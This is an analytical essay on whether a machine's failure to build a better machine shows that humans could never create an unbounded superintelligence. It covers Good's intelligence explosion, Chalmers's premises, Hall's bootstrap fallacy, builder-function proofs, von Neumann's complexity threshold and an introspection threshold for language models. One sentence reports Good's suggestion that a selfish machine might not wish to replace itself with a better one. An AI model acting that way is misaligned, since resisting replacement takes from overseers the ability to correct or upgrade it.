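# Does a machine that cannot build a better machine show that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence?

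## The claim and the terms it uses

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Much of the discussion of how one might arise focuses on a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in the late 1950s. In his account, a machine that is good enough at designing machines designs a better one, the better one designs its own successor, and ability keeps increasing with little further help from people.

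The claim is that if a machine cannot build a better machine, then humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence. "Unbounded" here means that the ability of the superintelligence, or of its line of successors, eventually passes any given level. The conclusion covers every way of creating one, including those in which people do all the designing and no machine ever improves itself. People and the machine both build things, so if the machine cannot build anything better than itself, it is natural to suspect that its makers would reach a limit too.

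The inference is a reconstruction. Parts of it appear in the literature on self-improving machines, but there is no canonical statement of the whole to settle what it means. Several of its key terms, including "machine", "cannot" and "better", can be read in more than one way.

### Good's argument

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is "good enough", people can use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" will follow. He did not say in that passage how good the machine must be. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate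 this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". His guess for the date was 1978.

The most widely quoted version came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people do. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. He wrote in the abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all the ones that come after the first.

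Good does not spell out the key step in the passage, from "surpasses people at design" to "could design even better machines", but there is a natural way to fill it in. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then human designers can produce a machine of that quality. A designer far better than any human should be able to produce a better machine than people can, and so one better than itself. That successor is a better designer again, and the same reasoning applies to it. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that David Chalmers later wrote this repetition out as a mathematical induction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI who opens a long study of the subject with Good's paragraph, remarks that many people have since questioned it.

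Suppose that people build a very able machine and ask it to build a better one, but it fails. Good's sequence then stops at its first step. Someone who draws the inference concludes from this failure that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence.

Good had also considered that machines might get stuck, though he did not reason from it in this way. In the 1962 essay he allowed that, contrary to his expectations, machines might never get beyond tasks needing a "modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory. In that case, he wrote, the main hope for an explosive development of science would lie in specially bred men and women of unusual genius. He thought it "odds on" that machines have no such limit, but added that if they did, it might last only until those human geniuses worked on the problem. So on his view, people could still remove a real limit on machines.

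### Self-improvement and the plateau

Good's ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's superintelligence are similar, but their definitions differ in a way that matters for the inference. Good's machine surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities, so by definition it is better than people at designing machines. Bostrom writes "virtually all", which allows exceptions. Designing machines could in principle be one of them, so an intellect could count as a superintelligence and still be mediocre at designing other intellects.

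Self-improvement means that a system changes itself, or builds a successor, so that the result performs better. Both cases count because it makes little difference to the argument whether the old machine survives. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses a separate term, self-modification, for software that rewrites its own code without performing better, such as a computer virus that alters its appearance to escape detection. His examples of self-improvement include genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions, keep the best and vary them. Such a program can improve by tuning its parameters, but it is unlikely to turn its basic method into a fundamentally more capable one.

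Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at producing the next one. Yampolskiy describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". He gives the example of memory chips. A system that buys more memory of the kind it already has will perform better, but it will not be any better at improving itself. To do that, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. He also includes in the term the idea that, in theory, a truly recursive system escapes diminishing returns and keeps making improvements that grow more substantial with time. It seems better to leave that out of the definition, because a system could improve recursively for a while and then stop.

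A system has reached a plateau when its attempts to improve itself no longer produce gains, whatever the cause. Yampolskiy's example is a program that rewrites human-written source code to run faster and is then applied to its own source code. The first pass might yield a version 20% more efficient and the second a further 3%, and after a few more passes the process settles at what he calls "a fixed point of zero improvement". The figures are only illustrative, but he says ordinary self-improving software typically follows this pattern, finding the easy gains early and then fewer and smaller ones.

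Because the definition includes "whatever the cause", the word "plateau" describes a curve that has gone flat without explaining why. A plateau can also come after any number of successful steps. If a machine builds a better one, which builds a better one still, and that third machine can go no further, then the premise "this machine cannot build a better machine" is true only of the third.

### Better at what

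The code-rewriting program gets better at one thing. Improvement in such software is easy to measure by checking whether the new version solves the same problems faster, with less memory, or with fewer errors. Improvement in general-purpose intelligence is harder to measure, as Yampolskiy points out, because a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, leaving it unclear whether the new version is an improvement. He suggests using IQ tests adapted for machines, provided that the scores correlate with the general factor that psychologists find behind performance on many mental tests.

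A machine might build another that plays chess or proves theorems better than it does, and still be unable to build one that is better overall. The premise that it cannot build a better machine would then be false if "better" means better at a particular task, but true if it means better overall. The inference requires the overall meaning, because a superintelligence has to excel across virtually all domains.

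Whether a machine counts as "better" also depends on whether speed counts. John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calculated from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power, that ten years after the arrival of a human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same cost would work 1,000 times as fast. It would need about a second to read and fully understand a typical book, ten minutes to complete a college course, including homework, and two or three hours to write a well-researched book. Hall admits that it is hard not to call such a machine more powerful than a human. He nevertheless tries to keep speed separate from ability, because speed alone does not let a computer compute anything that a slower one could not. By his standard, a machine that can only produce a faster copy of itself has not built a better machine, though it has for someone who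 counts speed.

Hall also distinguishes building an intellect equal to one's own from building a better one. Suppose humans, given enough time, can create an artificial intellect equal to a human. Because it equals a human, that intellect could then create another at the same level. Hall notes that this does not mean either the human or the machine could improve itself without limit. A machine that never manages to build a better one may still have no trouble building its equal.

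### Which machine

"A machine cannot build a better machine" may be a statement about one particular machine, such as a program that engineers set to improve itself and that then stalled. The code-rewriting program is one such machine. Hall mentions Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko as the usual examples. Both appeared to work well and then stopped making progress.

The claim that a machine cannot build a better machine may also mean that no machine of human ability, one that matches its makers, can build a machine that exceeds them. Most people who find the inference appealing probably have this version in mind, because it compares the machine directly with its makers. But it is vaguer than it looks, because an average adult, a first-rate research scientist and the whole scientific community are all "human", and a machine could match one without matching the next.

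The claim may instead apply to every machine, including superintelligent ones. Each machine would then be at most as capable as the one that built it, and any improvement would have to come from another source, such as human engineers. In 2015, Yampolskiy called whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one "the fundamental open problem" of research on recursive self-improvement.

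The claim about all machines implies the claim about machines of human ability and the claim about each particular machine. The narrower claims do not by themselves imply the broader ones. If one program stalls, concluding that all programs would stall requires a reason to think the rest are like it.

### Did not, cannot now, can never

The word "cannot" is at least as broad. People observe only that a machine *did not* build a better one, which does not show that it was unable to. Nobody may have asked it to, or it may have had other aims. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and he proposed to avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

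A machine may also try to build a better one and fail because it lacks the means. It *cannot with its present resources*, which include time, memory, processing power, information and money. In 2007 Hall estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers in the world could run a human-level AI, and that a whole machine of that class, IBM's Blue Gene, would yield an approximation of one normal human intelligence. He also thought that putting even a complete and valid theory of mind into software would take years, and that the early versions would be full of bugs. An AI in that position might well fail to produce a successor in its first year, but it could still succeed in its thirtieth, or on a hundred times the hardware.

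In the strongest sense, "cannot" means that the machine could *never* build a better one, whatever its resources and however long it tried. Hall gives a good example from outside computing. Chimpanzees would not produce an AI even as clever as a chimpanzee, however many years they spent on it. Neither more time nor more resources would help, because the obstacle is the kind of mind they have.

Each of these senses can go with each of the three claims about which machine is meant, so the premise has nine possible readings. The weakest is that some particular machine did not build a better one, which is already true of many machines. The strongest is that no machine of any kind ever can. Whichever reading one starts from, the conclusion is that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence.

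### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall reports that a dictum with "a fairly strong following" among researchers in AI and cognitive science holds that the notion of an unboundedly self-improving machine is a fallacy. This pessimism has an older name, the "bootstrap fallacy", after the picture of someone trying to rise into the air by pulling on his own bootstraps. The name can mislead newcomers because it refers to the supposed mistake of those who hope to build such a machine, not to the pessimists' own view.

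The dictum grew out of disappointment with attempts to build machines that learn and improve themselves. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field of AI, listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem to study and stated that some schemes for it already existed. In Hall's account, researchers repeatedly tried over the next half-century to build a system that would learn in a general way, but the systems that learned from experience could not learn outside an area fixed in advance, and the general ones had to be programmed with what they knew. Systems that did improve themselves would "run out of steam" at a disappointingly low level.

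Hall accepts the dictum as a description of many specific learning machines. He says the interesting question is whether it generalizes to all possible ones. He wrote in 2007 that the experimental evidence up to then supported the generalization, but he ultimately rejected it, arguing that unlimited learning is possible and that the human scientific community is an example of it.

The bootstrap dictum is the closest claim in the literature to the inference, but it covers only machines that improve themselves. The inference also rules out a superintelligence that human engineers build by hand, one improvement at a time, with the machine contributing nothing to its own design. A person could fully accept the dictum and still expect engineers to build one that way.

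## When the conclusion follows from the premises

To cover machines that people design by hand, the inference needs a premise that connects what people can build with what the machine can build. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. A certain machine, M, cannot build a machine better than M.
2. Whatever humans can build, M can build.
3. An unbounded superintelligence would be better than M.
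4. Therefore humans cannot build an unbounded superintelligence.

The argument is valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Suppose humans could build an unbounded superintelligence. Then M could build it too. The superintelligence would be better than M, so M could build a machine better than itself. That contradicts the first premise, so humans cannot build an unbounded superintelligence.

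The claim that an unbounded superintelligence would be better than M is hard to dispute, because an ability that eventually passes every level must also pass M's. The same claim about superintelligence in general is less certain, because M might already be a superintelligence.

The conclusion does not follow without the *parity premise*, the premise that M can build whatever humans can build. A pocket calculator cannot build a better calculator, but engineers have built many better ones. Similarly, humans might create dangerous superintelligent AIs without any help from AIs, as the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. The parity premise is easy to leave out because so much of the discussion treats self-improvement as the way to superintelligence. A writer in Scientific American, for example, holds that what matters for superintelligence is whether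 a system can use its skills to "reliably redesign and upgrade itself". Someone who thinks this way may conclude that a machine's failure to upgrade itself settles the question.

### How much parity requires

In Hall's example, an artificial intellect can build its equal because humans can. This relies on a limited form of parity. The inference needs much more, because it concludes that humans could *never* build an unbounded superintelligence. M must be able to build anything people could ever build, including with knowledge they gain later.

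If people built M themselves, parity also has the odd consequence that the best machine people could ever build is exactly as good as M. It is at least as good as M because people have already built M. It is no better than M because, under parity, it is no better than the best machine M can build, which is no better than M.

So anyone who concludes that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence because a human-made machine M failed to build a better one must believe that M's engineers have already reached the highest level people will ever reach. If the same engineers build a slightly better machine on their own the following year, one of the premises was false. Either M could have built that machine too, or M never matched its makers' ability.

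Without the assumption of parity, M's failure to build a better machine would instead be a reason to leave the designing to people. People have built M, and M can build nothing better than itself, so people can build machines at least as good as any that M can build.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The best-known argument in the opposite direction comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, who turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for an artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he suggests should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

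- There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster or a lack of interest. So a machine that could build a better one but isn't motivated to is not a counterexample.

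M's intelligence determines which of these premises the inference contradicts. Suppose first that M is no more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The conclusion that people cannot build anything better than M then implies that they cannot build AI+, which contradicts the extension premise.

Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of an *extendible method*, a way of creating intelligence that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is not more intelligent. He expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible. A team that reached human level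 with a learning algorithm could probably improve it further.

In this step, people make the improvements. A human-level machine M that cannot build a better machine therefore counts against the extension premise only if parity also holds. If it does, M could extend the method whenever people could. Since M cannot build a machine better than itself, people could not extend the method far enough to build one either.

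Chalmers considers a similar idea. He writes that an opponent might suggest that our capacity to create intelligence has limits, and that these lie "at just the point of creating human-level intelligence". He sees little antecedent plausibility in this. A limit at exactly that point would be a striking coincidence unless there were some general reason why builders cannot exceed their own level, and the inference does not provide one.

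Suppose instead that M is already an AI+. People have then built a machine more intelligent than themselves, so the extension premise is true and the inference contradicts the amplification premise. But if M is an AI++, the inference contradicts none of the premises. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to limit intelligence, and notes that his argument requires only enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps 100. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument and still hold that no line of machines improves forever.

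### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. By this thesis, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best machine people can design. The best machine people can design is at least as intelligent as the one they just built, so the one they built can build a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

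If people or their machines have built an M that is more intelligent than its builder but cannot build a machine better than itself, M is a counterexample to this thesis, though not necessarily a serious one. Chalmers allows that the thesis may fail for many systems, because his argument needs only one class of systems for which it holds and which people can start. M may lie outside that class.

The thesis could also fail even if every machine builds a better one. Chalmers calls diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his argument. In his example, a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above where it started. He still thinks proportionality is plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. He gives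 the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average human would have designed "nothing of importance".

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds this example far too weak. It comes from a single moment very early in computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many rounds of improvement. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. As evidence that returns usually fall, he cites the computer chip industry, which needed enormous increases in labour and capital to keep up its regular doublings from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

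Chalmers raises a similar doubt in his second paper called *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators. He reports that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley suggested a parallel with education. If we taught someone to be a "superteacher", who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better ones, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replies that it is far from clear that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may make diminishing returns inevitable. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can argue that designing AI is different, but they need to explain why.

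I cannot defend the word "always" in the thesis against these objections, but they also give the inference little support. Thorstad disputes the prediction of fast, sustained growth, but he does not claim that such growth is physically impossible. Slower growth can also be unbounded. If a line of machines started at 100 points and gained 10 in each generation, its percentage gains would keep shrinking, but it would eventually pass any level.

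### The builder function

The numbered argument has a gap because it covers only machines that humans build directly. A superintelligence also counts as unbounded if its line of successors passes every level. People might build a machine well below M whose later successors overtake M. To rule this out, the argument has to cover every builder in the chain.

The *builder function*, b(x), is the highest level of ability that a builder of ability x can give to something it builds. If b(100) = 125, for example, a builder at level 100 can build a machine at level 125 but nothing higher. Chalmers uses a similar quantity but defines it separately for each system. The builder function depends only on the builder's level, so any two builders of equal ability have the same limit.

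Let m be the ability of M and h the ability of humans, and make three assumptions:

- b never decreases, so a more able builder can always build at least as well as a less able one.
- b(m) ≤ m, so M cannot build its better.
- h ≤ m, so M is at least as able as humans.

In any chain where humans build a machine, that machine builds another, and so on, the humans start at or below m. A builder with ability x ≤ m can build a machine with ability at most b(x). Because b never decreases, b(x) ≤ b(m), and since b(m) ≤ m, the new machine is also at or below m. By induction, so is every machine in the chain.

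Since h ≤ m and b never decreases, b(h) ≤ b(m). M can therefore reach any level that humans can reach, so parity no longer has to be a separate premise. The proof also closes the gap, because a modest machine that people build is a builder at or below m, and none of its descendants can surpass M.

### A ceiling above the human level

The proof limits what people can achieve to M's level, which may be far above their own. Suppose that b(x) = 50 + 0.75x and that humans are at 100. They can build a machine at 125. That machine can build one at 143.75, which can build one at about 158. The distance to 200 shrinks by a quarter each time, so the chain approaches 200 without reaching it.

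A machine at exactly 200 could build its equal, since 50 + 0.75 × 200 = 200, but nothing better. If M is at 200, all the assumptions of the proof hold and its conclusion is true. Humans can still approach 200, twice their own level, but only with their machines' help, because under this rule they can build nothing above 125 by themselves.

The gains in this chain are 25, 18.75, about 14 and so on. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument, saying that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed its maker by at least as much as the first AI+ exceeded its own maker. In this example, that is 25 points, so the machine at 125 would have to build one at 150, but it can only reach 143.75. The amplification argument therefore fails at the second machine, even though every machine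 in the chain can build a better one. Chalmers's definitions set the size of the steps required without showing that such steps are possible, though McDermott's objection does not show that the steps must shrink. Chalmers accepts that proportionality is "the key issue".

The ceiling also depends on the constant in the formula, 50, which represents what a builder gets regardless of its own ability, such as hardware, data, tools or money. If the constant is 100 instead, the chain approaches 400.

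| Builder | Ability with a constant of 50 | Ability with a constant of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humans | 100 | 100 |
| First machine | 125 | 175 |
| Second machine | 143.75 | 231.25 |
| Third machine | 157.8 | 273.4 |
| Tenth machine | 194.4 | 383.1 |
| Ceiling | 200 | 400 |

The machine at 200 that could not build a better one can now build one at 250. Only what it receives from outside has changed. So the claim "M cannot build a better machine" is incomplete unless it specifies what M has available. Chalmers notes a similar difficulty about defeaters, since a shortage of resources might count either as something that prevents a system from using its capacity or as a sign that it never had the capacity.

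The ceiling also depends on the 0.75, which means that each extra point of ability in the builder adds only three quarters of a point to the best machine it can build. If each extra point added a full point, so that b(x) = 50 + x, every machine could build one 50 points better than itself and there would be no ceiling.

### What the proof assumes

The proof places every builder and every machine on a single scale of ability. It uses only the order of abilities, not the distances between them, so stretching or compressing the scale doesn't affect it, although phrases such as "twice the human level" would lose their meaning. The larger problem is that ability may not fit on a single scale. Chalmers tries to avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with a specific capacity, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with more of the same capacity. His argument then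 requires other abilities to increase along with that capacity.

The same replacement works in the proof, but it weakens the result. If x measures only the ability to build machines, the proof shows that no chain starting with humans produces a better machine-builder than M. A superintelligence far better than M at almost everything else might still emerge, since Bostrom's definition allows it to be mediocre at designing machines. Ruling this out would require a further premise that nothing can greatly surpass M in other domains without also being a better machine-builder.

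The same rule must also apply to all builders. If x measures intelligence, Thorstad's remark about Turing's contemporaries is a problem for this assumption, because a more intelligent person may be a worse designer. Humans and machines might differ in the same way. M could be at 200 and unable to build a better machine, while humans, at 100, could build one at 250 because they work differently. Parity would then fail even though M was more able than humans overall. It could also fail if M were less able than humans.

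Each machine in the chain also has a single builder. The function describes what one builder of ability x can do, not what a thousand of them could do together or what people could do with M. A team might build something that none of its members could build alone, so the proof limits a team only if the whole team counts as one builder with an ability no greater than m.

Finally, b stays the same at every step. If b is 50, the ceiling is 200 however many generations the chain runs. But if people keep adding hardware, data and knowledge from outside, b grows and the ceiling rises with it. A machine that could not build a better machine in one decade might then be able to in the next.

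## A machine less able than its makers

The proof that people can never build a machine better than M assumes that M is at least as able as they are. For most of history, no machine was close to that able. Like the pocket calculator, looms and steam engines never designed their successors, yet people kept improving them. At almost any time in the past three centuries, no existing machine could build a better one, but anyone who concluded that people could not either would have been proved wrong by the next improved loom.

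A defender of the inference may reply that these machines are irrelevant because they do not design anything. A machine that designs by the same rules as people, but less well, is a harder case because its failure could seem to show that people would fail too. Whether it does show this depends on how the quality of what a builder can make changes with the builder's ability. Builders may have to reach a certain level of ability before they can make things better than themselves rather than worse.

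### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

In a lecture in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed a level of this kind for machines that build machines. The proposal appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks edited and published in 1966, after von Neumann's death.

Von Neumann observed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that makes another must contain a complete description of it and rules for putting it together, so it seems that the maker must be more complicated. If machines built machines, each generation should then be simpler than the last, a tendency he called "degenerative". But he also observed that living things reproduce without getting simpler, and that today's organisms descend from much simpler ones.

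He used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved the things an object can do are, not how intricate the object is. It is therefore similar to the ability in the builder function. To avoid the contradiction, he proposed a critical size. A machine below that size can make only machines less complicated than itself, while a machine above it can make others that are equally or more complicated, and the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, given one or two dozen kinds of simple part, but said he had no good estimate.

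Self-reproduction mattered to him because a machine that copies itself exactly has made something as complicated as itself, which shows that machines need not degenerate. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get complex automata that could solve real problems.

His machine floats among an unlimited supply of parts. It has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller. It also carries a description, stored as a chain of parts much like a punched tape. To build some machine X, it works as follows:

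1. The controller makes the copier produce two copies of the description of X.
2. The controller makes the constructor build X, which uses up one copy.
3. The controller attaches the other copy to X and releases them together.

If X is the constructor, copier and controller combined, the result is a second complete machine that carries its own description and can repeat the process. Neither the constructor nor the copier alone breaks the rule of degeneration, because the constructor only builds a machine no more complicated than its description, and the copier only duplicates what it receives. The combination reproduces itself because it uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy.

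The description also lets changes pass from one generation to the next. Suppose the machine has an extra component that it does not need for reproduction. A random change to the part of the description that specifies this component produces offspring with an altered component, and they pass the alteration on. But a change to the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring sterile.

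Von Neumann claimed to have shown that machines can build copies of themselves. He was more cautious about whether simpler machines can lead to more complicated and more efficient ones, because he thought the question, and "efficiency" in particular, needed a clearer definition. His design shows how a machine can build its equal and how variations can be inherited, but not how a machine could deliberately design a better one. It does offer a reason why a machine might fail where its makers would succeed, which is that the machine may be below the critical size and its makers above it.

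### A threshold in the builder function

A machine less able than its makers may fail to build a better machine even if humans could start an unbounded chain of improvement. Suppose that the builder function is b(x) = x²/80. A machine at 60 can then build only up to 45, since 60²/80 = 45. Humans at 100 can build a machine at 125, which can build one at about 195, which can build one at about 477, and so on without limit.

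The threshold is 80, where b(80) = 80. A builder of ability x makes a product x/80 times as able as itself, so builders below 80 make something worse than themselves and builders above 80 make something better.

| Starting builder | First machine | Second machine | Third machine | Fourth machine |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 45 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 79 | 78.0 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 65.4 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
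| 81 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 88.4 | 97.6 |
| 100 | 125 | 195.3 | 476.8 | 2,842.2 |

Let M be the machine at 60. M cannot build a better machine, but humans can start an unbounded line of machines, so the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The inference fails here even though humans and M are both builders subject to the same rule, which is the natural defence of it. More able builders also never do worse than less able ones, so the only assumption of the proof that fails is that M is at least as able as humans.

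If there is a single threshold, M's failure shows only that the threshold is above 60, not whether humans are above or below it. With b(x) = x²/120, the threshold would be 120. M could build only to 30, and humans, at 100, could build only to about 83, so they would be stuck too. M fails under both rules, so we can't tell from its failure which rule holds.

The closer M's ability is to its makers', the more its failure suggests that they would fail too. If a machine at 60 fails, the threshold could be anywhere above 60, including well below its makers' 100. If a machine at 99 fails, makers at 100 are above the threshold only if it lies between 99 and 100.

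### Universality and the argument from animals

Hall asks whether minds have a comparable threshold, a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls it "universality". The word comes from the theory of computation, where a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. Hall's universality concerns learning, and a computer that is universal in the older sense can still run a program that never learns anything.

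His remark that chimpanzees will never build a chimp-level AI comes from an argument against universality. Many animals learn, and some teach, as cats do when they house-train their kittens. But every species has a clear limit to the concepts it can form. Humans are animals too. They learn a great deal in childhood, in well-defined phases such as learning language, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No human has ever gone through runaway self-improvement. Since no known intelligence is universal, he concludes, anyone who believes in universality has to show how it would work.

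Hall thinks that this inference generalizes from brains below the threshold, and he compares it with manufacturing. Living cells reproduce themselves all the time, but an observer who looked only at engineered factories, none of which can reproduce itself, might conclude that nothing can. The inference also fails when M is a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee cannot build anything better than itself, but it plainly does not follow that humans cannot build anything better than a chimpanzee.

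Whether humans are above the threshold is a separate question, and Hall's evidence is suggestive at best. Humans and chimpanzees have nearly the same genes, yet humans live all over the planet while chimpanzees, by his count, are about as numerous as the residents of Green Bay, Wisconsin. He infers that human ancestors "crossed some mental watershed". He also points to the Neanderthals, who had larger brains than ours but whose technology, on his account, stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, though he warns that his source on them was already out of date. This is a good argument that a large difference in ability separates humans from their relatives, but a weaker one that human ability has no ceiling, because a species could be far ahead of chimpanzees and still reach a limit.

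Hall suspects that the average individual may be just below universality. He puts the IQ that a research scientist needs at about 140, and asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done" while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. He admits that these numbers are only a rough guide, because IQ tests measure skills that correlate with innovation, not innovation itself. He bases his firmer case for human universality on the scientific community as a whole. But if he is right about individuals, engineers could build a machine that matches an average adult, see it fail to build a better machine, and still be able to build one themselves.

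As he warns, an intellect that can build its equal may still be unable to improve without limit. In the table, the builder at 80 produces another at 80, which does the same, so ability never rises. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine could be in this position, and so could humans.

A line of machines that starts above the threshold for self-improvement may still stop improving. Yampolskiy observes that a squirrel isn't intelligent enough to understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that self-improvement may require more complexity than the system can understand. He calls this the "Munchausen obstacle". A system may also need exponentially more intelligence to understand itself as it grows more complex, so one that fully understands itself at first may lose that understanding as it improves. If so, improvement would start at one threshold and stop at a higher one, and builders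 between the two could improve their line for a while, but not without limit.

### An introspection threshold for language models

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply von Neumann's idea to the systems behind today's chatbots. They propose that a self-improving program needs introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. The definition covers what the program computes, not whether it is conscious.

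Zhang and colleagues start with a quine, a program that prints its own source code. It contains a template and instructions for filling in the template with itself, so it uses the same text twice, as von Neumann's machine does. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that programs can obtain their own code in this way and do more with it than print it. They use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same.

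They prove that some finite series of self-modifications leads from such a program to any other program, and that every part of the original can be changed, including the part that makes the modifications. But the proof works by stepping through possible pieces of code in order, with an evaluator that accepts everything, so the reachable programs include all the bad ones. It gives no reason to expect the system to find a better program.

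They also prove a result in the other direction, for a finite program that receives no copy of its code from outside and computes its own changes. If such a program can make any change to any part of itself and keep that ability afterwards, it must contain a description of its whole working body and a mechanism for expanding the description. The proof uses the edit that changes nothing. To carry out this edit, the program has to output all of its own code. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the program must generate the code from a description.

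Another theorem is that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that program meets a given standard of performance. A program that can rewrite all of its own code may therefore still have no reliable way to tell which rewrites are improvements. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having the program judge only the behaviour it observes in a limited simulation.

The threshold is a conjecture. Its formal version holds that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this introspective structure. In the informal version, AI systems below a critical level of self-modelling accumulate errors and stall, while those at or above it improve in every round. Neither version follows from the theorems. The theorem about descriptions covers programs that can edit *every* part of themselves, but a system might go on improving for a long time while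 editing only some of its parts. According to the paper, having the right structure also would not guarantee better performance.

They assess current language models on four abilities, and find them wanting on each:

- Models have partial knowledge of what they can and cannot do.
- Their ability to predict their own behaviour is weak, and the evidence for it conflicts. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it, while Song and colleagues found no such advantage across 21 models in a study of judgements about language.
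- They detect their own errors unreliably, and reflecting on a wrong answer can reinforce it.
- Their changes to themselves are shallow, and the gains stop within a few rounds.

Zhang and colleagues call this "quasi-introspection" and suggest structural reasons for it. They find no established evidence that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights, the numbers set in training that store a model's abilities. The weights would also be far too large to fit in the text a model can process at once. Programs built around a model can sometimes rewrite the surrounding code, but this does not change the model. A single pass through a standard model allows only a limited depth of computation. Writing out intermediate steps extends that depth, but the steps record the model's text, not the workings of its weights. A model's statements of uncertainty may only repeat how people write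 about uncertainty.

They conclude only that the available evidence does not establish that current models have crossed the threshold, which is weaker than showing that the models are below it. The studies they survey go back to 2022, and the older ones tested models that developers have long since replaced.

Even if the conjecture is correct, it concerns systems that modify themselves. A system that builds something else needs a description of what it is building, as in von Neumann's design, but may know very little about itself. Human programmers, for example, have built a long series of better and better machines without understanding their own brains. Yampolskiy points out that they have access to their own source code, in the form of DNA, but do not understand how it produces their intelligence. He offers this as a reason to doubt that human-level ability is enough for self-improvement.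 A language model could therefore stall because it falls short of the introspection threshold, while its engineers need not face that obstacle.

### Finding the threshold

One objection to all these thresholds is that they can excuse any failure, so no result could count against the idea. If a machine stalls, a believer can say that it was below the threshold. If a more able machine also stalls, the believer can say that the threshold is higher than people thought.

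Hall's universality is the most open to the charge of circularity, because he defines it as the level at which a program can improve itself without limit. Saying that a program stalled because it was below universality means only that it stalled because it could not improve itself without limit. Von Neumann's count of parts is independent of the outcome, but it depends on what one takes as a part. He noted that if the parts were as elaborate as whole organisms, there would be no problem left to solve. He conceded that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it, and hoped that the right concept would emerge from studying examples, as energy and entropy had in physics. Zhang and colleagues improve on this by naming abilities that researchers can test separately, but they have no single measure of where a model stands and leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

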